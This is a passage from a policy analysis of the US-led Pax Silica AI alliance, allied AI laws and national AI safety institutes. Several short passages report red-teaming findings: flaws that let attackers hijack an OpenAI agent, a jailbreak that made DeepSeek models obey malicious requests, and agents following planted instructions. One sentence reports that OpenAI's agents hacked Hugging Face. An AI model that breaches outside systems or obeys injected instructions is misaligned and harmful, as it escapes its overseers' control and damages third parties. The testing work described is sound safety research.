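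Governments in the middle group resented the rule. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in that group, including Poland and Portugal, and the European Commission complained that buyers in those countries posed no security risk. Nvidia objected to losing sales. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

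The security conditions were partly kept in individual deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Every country can read a published rule to see what it must do to get more chips, whereas buyers seeking separate licences each have to negotiate, and the United States can change its terms from one licence to the next.

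### The export programme and the technology deals

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed to supply American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". An executive order that month created the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The government can support the best packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

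Each package must include measures to keep the models and systems secure, such as protection against hackers. A package could meet this requirement without anyone checking whether the model would help a user make a biological weapon. Sellers must follow American export controls, but the order does not require the buyer's government to adopt or repeal any AI safety law.

The technology agreements the United States signed with Britain in September 2025, and with Japan and South Korea the following month, cover testing in more detail. Under each, CAISI and the partner's AI safety institute are to work together on ways of measuring AI models, on standards and on understanding the most capable systems. The British agreement adds staff exchanges. All three also promote "pro-innovation" AI policy and exports of AI technology.

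These clauses describe convergence rather than deference, but they do not require anyone to test a model or CAISI to share its findings. The agreements are also not binding. The British one was to take effect alongside progress on a wider trade deal, and in December 2025 the United States suspended it, including its clause on AI testing, because of disputes over matters such as food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. The two institutes had been cooperating since 2024 and could continue without the agreement.

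### The Pax Silica texts, clause by clause

The bloc's two main texts are each a page or two long. Members have been signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* since December 2025, and governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* at a summit in Washington in June 2026.

| Subject | Declaration | Joint Statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | Nothing on AI regulation | Policies that promote innovation and investment, and a "pro-growth regulatory environment" |
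| Security | Reliable supply chains, secure investment, and cooperation to keep sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control" | "Secure and trusted AI ecosystems" |
| Trust | "Trustworthy systems", and trusted developers, vendors and networks | Trusted models, semiconductors and connectivity |
| Access to technology | Members will "endeavor" to give trusted partners the full range | Wider access to computing power, and possible joint exports of AI systems |
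| Unfair competition | Coordination against dumping and overcapacity | Support for fair competition in general |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reporting incidents | Nothing | Nothing |

The word "safety" does not appear in either text. The Declaration comes closest when it describes "trustworthy systems" as essential to security and prosperity, but it does not define them or explain how a government could identify one. Elsewhere the texts mostly apply "trusted" to partners, suppliers and networks, so the word depends more on who made a product than on how it behaves. Under this usage, a badly tested American model could count as trusted, but good testing probably would not qualify a Chinese one.

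The only mention of testing is in the Joint Statement's clause on regulation, which says signatories want rules that let companies and others "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". The clause is about giving developers room to try out their products. A government could read it as support for safety tests, but having no such tests would be equally consistent with it.

That clause is also the one most likely to weaken safety standards. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the signatories as choosing pro-growth policies over strict regulations. This goes further than the declaration, which never mentions strict regulation and lets each government decide what helps growth. A government could argue that mandatory testing helps growth by preventing accidents and reassuring customers. But the United States could just as easily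 object to an ally's law by citing the clause the ally had signed.

The clause on sensitive technology commits members to cooperate in enforcing their own policies, which in practice include export controls and foreign investment screening. This supports a rule on access to technology, like the CoCom lists, although CoCom's members also agreed on which goods to control.

The UAE has offered to do more than the texts require. In February 2026 G42 proposed a system that would continuously verify where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are doing. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the UAE has since proposed a similar idea as a model for other members. If G42's system works, it would provide some of the chip tracking that Belfield wanted, but the UAE is offering it to reassure Washington that the chips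 will not end up in China.

Neither text is binding. The signatories only "aim", "seek" and "intend" to act. Tao (2026) reported in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article for China's Global Times, that the European Commission had confirmed the Declaration is only a political statement. On safety, the texts contain even less than what Drezner called sham standards, in which governments at least agree on a principle.

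### Who signed, and what Europe avoided

Seven countries signed the Declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Canada, Taiwan and the EU attended as guests. India signed during its AI summit in February 2026, and the Netherlands and Germany had joined by the June summit. By August 2026 the Declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, and the Joint Statement had 35.

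Some counts of Pax Silica's members are higher because they include Taiwan, which endorsed the principles in a separate statement, as StartMag explains. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the 35 signatories of the Joint Statement "countries and regions" in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). At least ten of them had not signed the Declaration, including Bahrain, which was not a member of Pax Silica.

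The EU signed the Declaration on 25 June 2026. France had objected, calling Pax Silica an attempt to colonise Europe. But Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined on their own, and The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that the Commission pressed governments to sign as a bloc. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites secure chip supplies and new opportunities for European business as the reasons for signing.

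It is less clear whether the EU also accepted the Joint Statement. The Commission's announcement mentions only the Declaration and does not discuss AI regulation. The EU would have had good reason to hesitate, because it has the most extensive AI law of any American ally. Signing the Joint Statement, unlike signing the Declaration, would have risked the United States using a promise of "pro-growth" regulation against it.

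In November 2026 the United States proposed to turn Pax Silica into a broader pact on economic security. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to the proposal's vague definitions and feared it would limit their freedom to regulate. They also disliked the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration now uses for all AI.

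Ten countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. None of them belongs to the EU. This pattern fits Drezner better than Simmons, because the EU declined to sign a text that might have limited its rules, while smaller partners signed. However, Europe gave up little by refusing, as nobody had made access to chips conditional on signing.

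The San Francisco Declaration is more precise than the earlier texts about what its members want to protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department press release, describes two categories. One is technology that a hostile country could steal or buy to gain a military or economic advantage. The other is infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and data networks, whose failure or capture would do serious harm. Five working groups will cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

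Members could in principle use the group on security and resilience to discuss how to test models, but they could equally use the group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" to discuss which laws to avoid. The State Department's account does not mention testing models or reporting accidents involving them, and it describes signatories concerned mostly about harm from hostile states and disrupted supplies.

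### What the United States asks of its own developers

Since the autumn of 2025 the United States has paid much more attention to the risks of advanced models at home. It had begun with voluntary testing, under August 2024 agreements that let CAISI examine OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

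In June 2026 President Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and his order stated that no licence was required. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and users regained access only on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will find it hard to treat the next request as voluntary.

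The Washington summit on the Joint Statement took place on 25 and 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still off the market. The National (2026) contrasted the company's troubles with the administration's professed commitment to deregulation. The American government was asking 35 governments to favour growth in their regulation while it kept two of America's most advanced models from the public. A supporter of the policy could argue that the two were consistent, because the government intervened against particular models and left the rest of the industry alone. But an ally that wanted the same power would need to pass a law, which the Joint Statement might discourage.

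The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with the president, followed on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

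American developers now face several of the requirements that O'Keefe and Belfield wanted every bloc member to impose, such as tests before release and outside audits. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, told Axios (2026) in September that the United States and Europe often end up addressing the same safety concerns, although American safeguards come through state laws and court cases. She was speaking at a G20 meeting where the United States was urging other countries to avoid Europe's approach.

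### Whether the American rules reach allies

No Pax Silica document extends these arrangements to other members. The June order gives early access only to the US government, and the Accord is between American companies and the White House. A Japanese or Dutch developer has no obligations under either, and its government has not promised to impose any.

Allies benefit indirectly from American testing. American companies sell much the same models everywhere, so if CAISI finds a flaw in one and the developer fixes it, users in Seoul are safer too. In the 1990s, by contrast, American export rules left allied users with weaker encryption. The benefit will last only as long as the United States keeps testing and the companies keep cooperating, and allied governments have no say over either.

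Allies would also struggle to copy the American approach. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Other countries could adopt American accounting rules or reactor regulations because the United States had published them. But if Japan wanted to apply the American limit on dangerous models, it could not find out how dangerous a model has to be before the United States blocks it. Allies may be able to copy the minimum standards due in January, if the White House publishes them in enough detail.

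Under Pax Silica, allied governments rely on American decisions about American AI models without a right to see the evidence behind them. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has an agreement with the FAA and the power to ground American airliners, and Pax Silica gives allies nothing comparable for AI models. When EASA lost confidence in the FAA's work on the 737 MAX, it could demand to see the evidence.

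The withdrawal of 12 June also showed that the American government can remove a model from the market very quickly. This is reassuring if the model is dangerous, but an ally whose hospitals or armed forces depend on the model could lose access to it through a decision in Washington that the ally had no part in.

### Are American systems safer than their rivals?

Supporters of Pax Silica argue that if American and allied companies don't supply the world with AI, Chinese companies will, and their systems may be less secure. Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* warns that without cooperation among like-minded countries, many could be left behind or turn to less secure AI. By this reasoning, a bloc that spreads secure systems would make people safer even if its members never agreed on a safety standard.

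Some evidence supports this. In September 2025 CAISI compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with several American ones. When testers used a common trick to get around the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely to follow instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.

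CAISI had an interest in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American exports. A gap of 94 to 8 is too large for that interest to explain, but it compares particular models from 2025, and later Chinese models may have better safeguards. More importantly, the American models did well because their developers had trained them to refuse and tested whether they did. Pax Silica does not require developers to keep doing so. If competition led an American company to cut its testing, its product would still count as "trusted" under the bloc's texts.

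The argument is strongest for countries that had no plans to regulate AI and would otherwise have bought a Chinese system. It is much weaker for Britain, Japan and the EU, which mostly use American systems already. Their alternative to lightly regulated American AI is to use the same systems with more safety requirements.

Bean sees another advantage in the loose design of Pax Silica, which lets the United States make a separate agreement with each partner based on what that partner can offer, whether minerals, factories or money. Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the partnership as the front end of an effort to promote American technology. According to Brussels Report (2026), Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, contrasts "innovation sovereignty" with the "digital sovereignty" favoured at the United Nations. He argues that digital sovereignty leads countries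 to spend money duplicating one another's work.

Duplicating AI development across countries has some value for safety, although duplication is wasteful in many industries. A country with its own developers has people who understand the technology well enough to question an American decision, as EASA's engineers did with the 737 MAX. If each member supplied one part and the United States supplied the models, the bloc might be more efficient, but most members might be unable to judge those models themselves.

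Critics within the bloc's camp have mostly complained that Pax Silica does too little. Bean lists the criticisms that it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and oddly selective, since Canada and Mexico are not members. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* points out that the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China the same week it launched this partnership, which is meant to compete with China.

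The United States has also promised Pax Silica's partners little money so far. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids for a project of up to $50 million to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. The public listing for the Panama project gave its estimated total funding as zero. Funding matters for safety because a leading state can buy cooperation as well as compel it, but the United States has not promised its partners the compensation for regulating that O'Keefe proposed.

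### China's alternative

In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang warned at the time that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese state media have made the same complaint about Pax Silica. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the ten November signatories an exclusive small circle.

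China presents its organisation as open to all countries, especially developing ones, but has courted Europe less actively. EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reports that, according to the Commission, the EU had received no formal invitation to join as of 23 October 2026.

On paper, the Chinese approach covers safety more fully. When Li proposed the organisation, China also published an action plan for the global governance of AI. The plan calls for assessing the risks of AI systems, building ways to test them, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. The Pax Silica Declaration and the Joint Statement have no equivalent. But the Chinese plan does not specify which models developers should test, what result would stop a release or who would check, and it binds no country.

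China requires companies to assess many AI services before offering them to its public. Much of that assessment checks for content the government has banned, including political criticism. If China's partners copied its rules, they would get some protection against dangerous systems, but also a good deal of censorship. An American ally that wants stricter safety testing has little reason to turn to China for it, so the United States is under less pressure to offer a standard of its own.

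## AI laws in allied countries under US pressure

The United States began attacking the European Union's AI Act in early 2025, and in July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of it. But the United States had not complained about most of the postponed provisions, and Europe had its own reasons for the delay. The case that the United States influenced policy is stronger in Britain, where the government promised in 2024 to pass a law on the most powerful AI models but failed to do so.

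### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has two main sets of rules. One covers *high-risk* uses of AI, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. The other covers *general-purpose models*, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Anyone who sells such a model in the EU must document it, explain its limits to the businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data.

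Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold Belfield proposed. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. No other ally has a law so close to what O'Keefe and Belfield wanted bloc members to adopt.

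A code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign it must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, and must report the most serious incidents within two days. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

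### American objections and European delays

| Date | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | | A report by Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank, blames regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology |
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President Vance warns in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry | The Commission plans to withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI |
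| April 2025 | The US Mission to the EU asks for a pause in the AI Act | The Commission refuses |
| July 2025 | | The Commission refuses again and publishes the code |
| 2 August 2025 | | Duties on new general-purpose models begin |
| 25 August 2025 | President Trump threatens tariffs and limits on chip exports over foreign digital rules | |
| 19 November 2025 | | The Commission proposes delaying the high-risk rules |
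| 24 November 2025 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick links lower steel tariffs to changes in EU digital rules | |
| 27 July 2026 | | The delay takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |

Vance's speech on 11 February cannot have caused the withdrawal. The Commission announced the withdrawal the same day, but it had spent months preparing its plans for the year.

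The April letter is better evidence of pressure. The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) reported that it went to the Commission and several European governments. According to PYMNTS, the US used the letter to call the code too onerous and ask the EU to pause the Act until it had dealt with American objections. The Commission replied that it would not back down, but the code came out ten weeks after its 2 May deadline. The letter may have contributed to that delay, though Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* also describes an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies.

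The delayed code may also have become weaker. Fortune (2025) reported that a month before the letter became public, lawmakers who had helped write the Act were worried that the Commission was diluting the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first. Many European companies also wanted a milder code, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to Washington.

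In August, Trump threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries that kept digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. He was trying to use access to the chips as leverage against regulation. He did not name the AI Act, but European officials could easily see that it might be the next target.

Three months later the Commission proposed the *digital omnibus*, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The rules for most high-risk uses, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The omnibus also narrowed the definition of high-risk AI in some products. But it added new prohibitions and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). During the negotiations, lawmakers restored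 a requirement that companies register systems they consider exempt, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports.

Europe had good reasons of its own for the delay. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready, and that member states were also worried. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models (Pinsent Masons). That month a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause or grace period (Lewis Silkin, 2025). By November the Commission had changed its mind about the high-risk rules, but it left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged.

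The Commission delayed rules that burden European banks, employers and manufacturers. If American pressure had been the main cause, it would probably have delayed the duties on general-purpose models first, since they fall mostly on American developers and the April letter had attacked the code that implements them. With bank capital, by contrast, the Commission had postponed the trading rules that mattered most for competition with Wall Street. American pressure may still have helped the omnibus advance, since Lutnick made his demand five days after the Commission proposed it, when governments and the European Parliament had yet to approve it.

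The omnibus did weaken the rules on general-purpose models in one small way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the omnibus removed the Commission's power to give codes of practice general validity. The Commission therefore has one less way to extend the code's influence to companies like Meta that did not sign it.

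### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The unit that evaluates models started with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, put about 20 experts on the Boeing 737 MAX alone, so 36 people will struggle to examine the models of every large developer.

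The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

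Several civil society groups and researchers want the Commission to go further by evaluating models and, if necessary, fining developers and removing models from the market. They also want it to be able to check what developers report, because the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. The United States has objected to the rules, but the EU has not yet imposed a large fine or banned an American model under them, so its willingness to enforce them despite US pressure has not been fully tested.

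The Commission's Henna Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the Act and to seek global safety rules despite American resistance. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The incidents seem to have made European officials value strict rules more, as a serious accident does for the ally in the first section's game.

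### South Korea and Japan

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, before Trump returned to office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of models that reach a training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's, and are also state of the art and capable of serious harm. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would face extra duties in Europe but not in South Korea.

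The South Korean government has deferred fines under its AI law for at least a year, and the maximum is only 30 million won, about $20,000. There is little sign that it deferred them to please the United States. Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready, and a fine that small hardly matters to OpenAI or Google. American demands focused on other digital rules. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, which did not mention the AI law, South Korea promised that its rules on online platforms and network fees would not discriminate against American companies. The government has continued to build on the AI law, and in the summer of 2026 it was consulting on further rules for developers above the training threshold.

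Japan's AI law of May 2025 is much weaker. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but contains no penalties. A team from the ruling party had proposed a stricter law in February 2024, with penalties for developers of the most powerful models. By the end of that year, a government panel had chosen to rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. American pressure probably had little to do with this shift, since the panel decided after Trump's election but before he took office, and Japan also wanted to encourage an AI industry that lagged behind others.

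Japanese companies may take voluntary rules more seriously than the law requires. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Since June 2026, Japanese guidelines have also required companies that supply generative AI to the government to test their systems before release and again after major updates. A leading state that looked only at Japan's statutes would underestimate the country's safety standards.

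### Britain and Canada

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government repeated the promise in July, and in November a minister said that legislation would come the following year. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and feared a law would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Schwab and colleagues found that, as of 30 July 2026, no British law placed a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

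This is good evidence of suppression, because the British government had a plan and a timetable before American policy changed. No American threat against the bill has come to light. Britain seems to have chosen lax rules because strict ones might drive away investment, as Simmons's theory predicts. The government had other reasons to hesitate, including slow economic growth and a domestic dispute over AI and copyright, so the bill might have stalled anyway. The government also resisted Washington on some matters. In December 2025 it still had its digital services tax, even though the United States had just suspended the two countries' technology agreement partly because of that tax.

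Canada's AI bill lapsed before the US pressure began. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. It was still in committee on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, when Prime Minister Trudeau suspended Parliament and all unfinished bills lapsed.

It is harder to explain why Canada has not tried again. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, the new minister for AI, said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation. Later that month Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, which showed how costly such disputes could be. But a Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues attributed the reluctance to a wish to commercialise AI. Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, so it has not lost interest in safety. The Pax Silica statement on "pro-growth" regulation dates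 from June 2026, too late to explain these decisions.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues provide the widest survey of AI policy outside the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidelines, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions with no frontier model developer. The jurisdictions included the EU and many American allies, but also countries such as Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. The researchers read the original texts and recorded a rule as missing only after completing the same search in every jurisdiction. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

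They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, and sorted them into four areas:

| Area | Main findings |
| --- | --- |
| Assessing large-scale risks | 16 jurisdictions have provisions, but fewer than a quarter of these require anyone to share the results with a named authority |
| Testing models and checking claims | 136 provisions, of which six are binding |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 127 prohibitions, of which 56 percent do not say how anyone would detect a breach |
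| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions, of which three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions cover at least three of the areas, although the number is given as fifteen in the paper's conclusion. Only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are legally binding. The EU has 26, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Many of the binding provisions concern specific fields. Brazil's apply to its courts, elections and criminal law, and Britain's to online safety and crime.

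The study concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but it also counts Article 30 of the South Korean law as a binding evaluation rule for developers. The article only requires companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI certified, which may explain the inconsistency. Most countries with an AI safety institute have not given it legal power to act on its findings.

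These numbers cannot show whether the United States weakened anyone's laws. The researchers recorded the rules as they stood in July 2026 and had no comparable survey from 2024, so a country that dropped a strict bill would look the same as one that never wanted one. They also did not record why governments acted. The experts they interviewed about Chile gave domestic reasons for its stalled bill, including opposition from industry, academics and civil society, and a new government that did not support it.

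The pattern does not match dependence on the United States very well either. Japan and South Korea both rely on American troops and chips, but Japan has no binding provisions, while South Korea places written duties on developers. Domestic politics must explain much of that difference. The EU scores high partly because the four areas and definitions used in the scoring are partly based on EU law.

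### Can strict rules spread from Europe alone?

Even if no other government copies the EU's AI Act, it could protect people outside Europe by changing how American companies build their models. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the *Brussels effect*. A famous example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reports that Angela Merkel and Ursula von der Leyen called for a similar law for AI in 2019. If the effect works for AI, strict standards could spread without the leading state's help.

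*Brussels effect or experimentalism* discusses an important condition, non-divisibility, which means that a company cannot easily serve Europe separately. Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, doubts that most AI rules meet it. The GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that store and process data, so keeping a weaker version for other countries made little sense. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and write detailed safety documents only for Europe. Schwab and colleagues contrast this view with that of the researcher M. V. Iradukunda, who argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Iradukunda expects developers that sign the code to follow it worldwide, because making a different model for each market would be too expensive.

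Suppose that removing instructions for making biological weapons from the training data costs $10 million, while training a second model for Europe costs $500 million. If Europe requires the removal, a developer will do it once and sell the safer model everywhere. But if Europe instead requires $10 million of paperwork, the developer can send the documents only to Brussels.

The code asks for both kinds of measure, so each side is partly right. Filtering training data protects users everywhere, while incident reports and limits on who can use a model can apply in Europe alone. Testing falls in between, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw for its European report has good reason to fix it for everyone, but could also release the model elsewhere first. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming uncertainty about European rules. Christoph himself accepts that rules for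 frontier models may eventually require changes to the models, and that these changes could spread if the EU specifies them early enough.

Safety test reports can also spread among allies if they are easy to reuse. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposed a standard format for reporting how a developer tested a model, who did the testing and what access they had. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then use the European report without ordering new tests. This would help smaller allies, which have much less power than the EU to demand such evidence.

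Even if American developers become more careful, it will be hard to know how much of the change Europe caused. California passed a law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, so some of the same companies would have had to do similar work anyway.

### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks allied governments should stop trying to control how American companies develop AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he accepts that companies can't feasibly build wholly separate products for each market, so European rules can in principle change development. But he thinks laws like the GDPR spread because few politicians took notice until companies had adapted to them. Presidents now follow AI, and a developer that finds a European rule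 too burdensome can ask the US government to retaliate.

He also thinks the attempt is harmful because it uses up an ally's limited influence over the United States and lets American opponents of regulation describe safety rules as a European import. He thinks allies should defend themselves against criminals and terrorists who use AI, and prepare to lose jobs and tax revenue to American companies. In *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), he and Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, argue that countries without frontier developers can still compete in adapting AI to their own governments and economies.

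Leicht is right that retaliation is the main threat to the EU's rules, and better defences against misuse would help whatever happens to the AI Act. But some dangers are very hard to control after a model's release. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. The developer's choices about training data and safety training largely determine whether a model can produce them, and the victims may live anywhere. A country that regulates only deployment would have to pursue the people who make such images and would have no power over the developer that could have prevented them.

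Most of the countries in the study have already taken something like Leicht's approach. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 concern how people use AI and 24 concern what a system can do. The EU has done the reverse since 2025, putting its duties on model developers into effect on schedule while delaying its rules on high-risk uses.

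## Allied AI safety institutes: converging, deferring or diverging

Few allied governments require anyone to test frontier models, though many have an institute that tests them. These institutes have moved towards common methods, and Britain has lately done more than the United States to organise that work. But they rely on American companies for access to the models, and in September 2026 the White House interrupted the best-funded institute's access.

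### The network and its members

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The others were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members planned to share research, build common ways to test advanced AI, help each other interpret the results similarly, and include countries at every level of development. They did not promise to test any particular model or to act on what they found.

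At the launch, governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content that could deceive people, according to a 2024 fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. The American share was $3.8 million from USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025.

The institutes differ greatly in size and power:

| Institute | Size | Power over developers | Known access to models |
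| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year | None | Unreleased models, if companies agree |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | None of its own, but its parent department runs export controls | Unreleased models |
| EU AI Office | 36 staff in its model evaluation unit in August 2026 | Can demand information, evaluate models and fine developers | Models on the EU market |
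| Canada | C$50 million over five years | None | Mainly public models |
| Australia | A$29.9 million at its launch | None | Mainly public models |
| Singapore | About S$10 million a year for the university centre that hosts it | None | Mainly public models |
| Japan | About 30 staff in 2025, with plans to grow | None | Mainly public models, plus work with Anthropic on testing methods |
| South Korea | Planned for about 30 staff | None | Mainly public models |
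| France | Four existing public bodies working together | None | Mainly public models |

Britain spends far more than anyone else on testing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. The United States can do more than CAISI's budget suggests, because the institute also leads a task force that includes the National Security Agency and the departments of Defense and Energy. Those agencies know things about weapons and hacking that few allied testers could learn on their own.

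### Joint tests

Two institutes can test the same model and get very different scores without either making a mistake. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hacking problem each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10 percent. Another that allows ten attempts, and counts the problem as solved if any of them works, will report about 65 percent (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>).

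The network has run three joint exercises, largely to find out how much such choices matter.

| Date | Led by | Models | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | Academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and false statements about a text the model has been given |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Five kinds of harm, in ten languages |
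| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | Several open and closed models | Agents that might leak private data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks |

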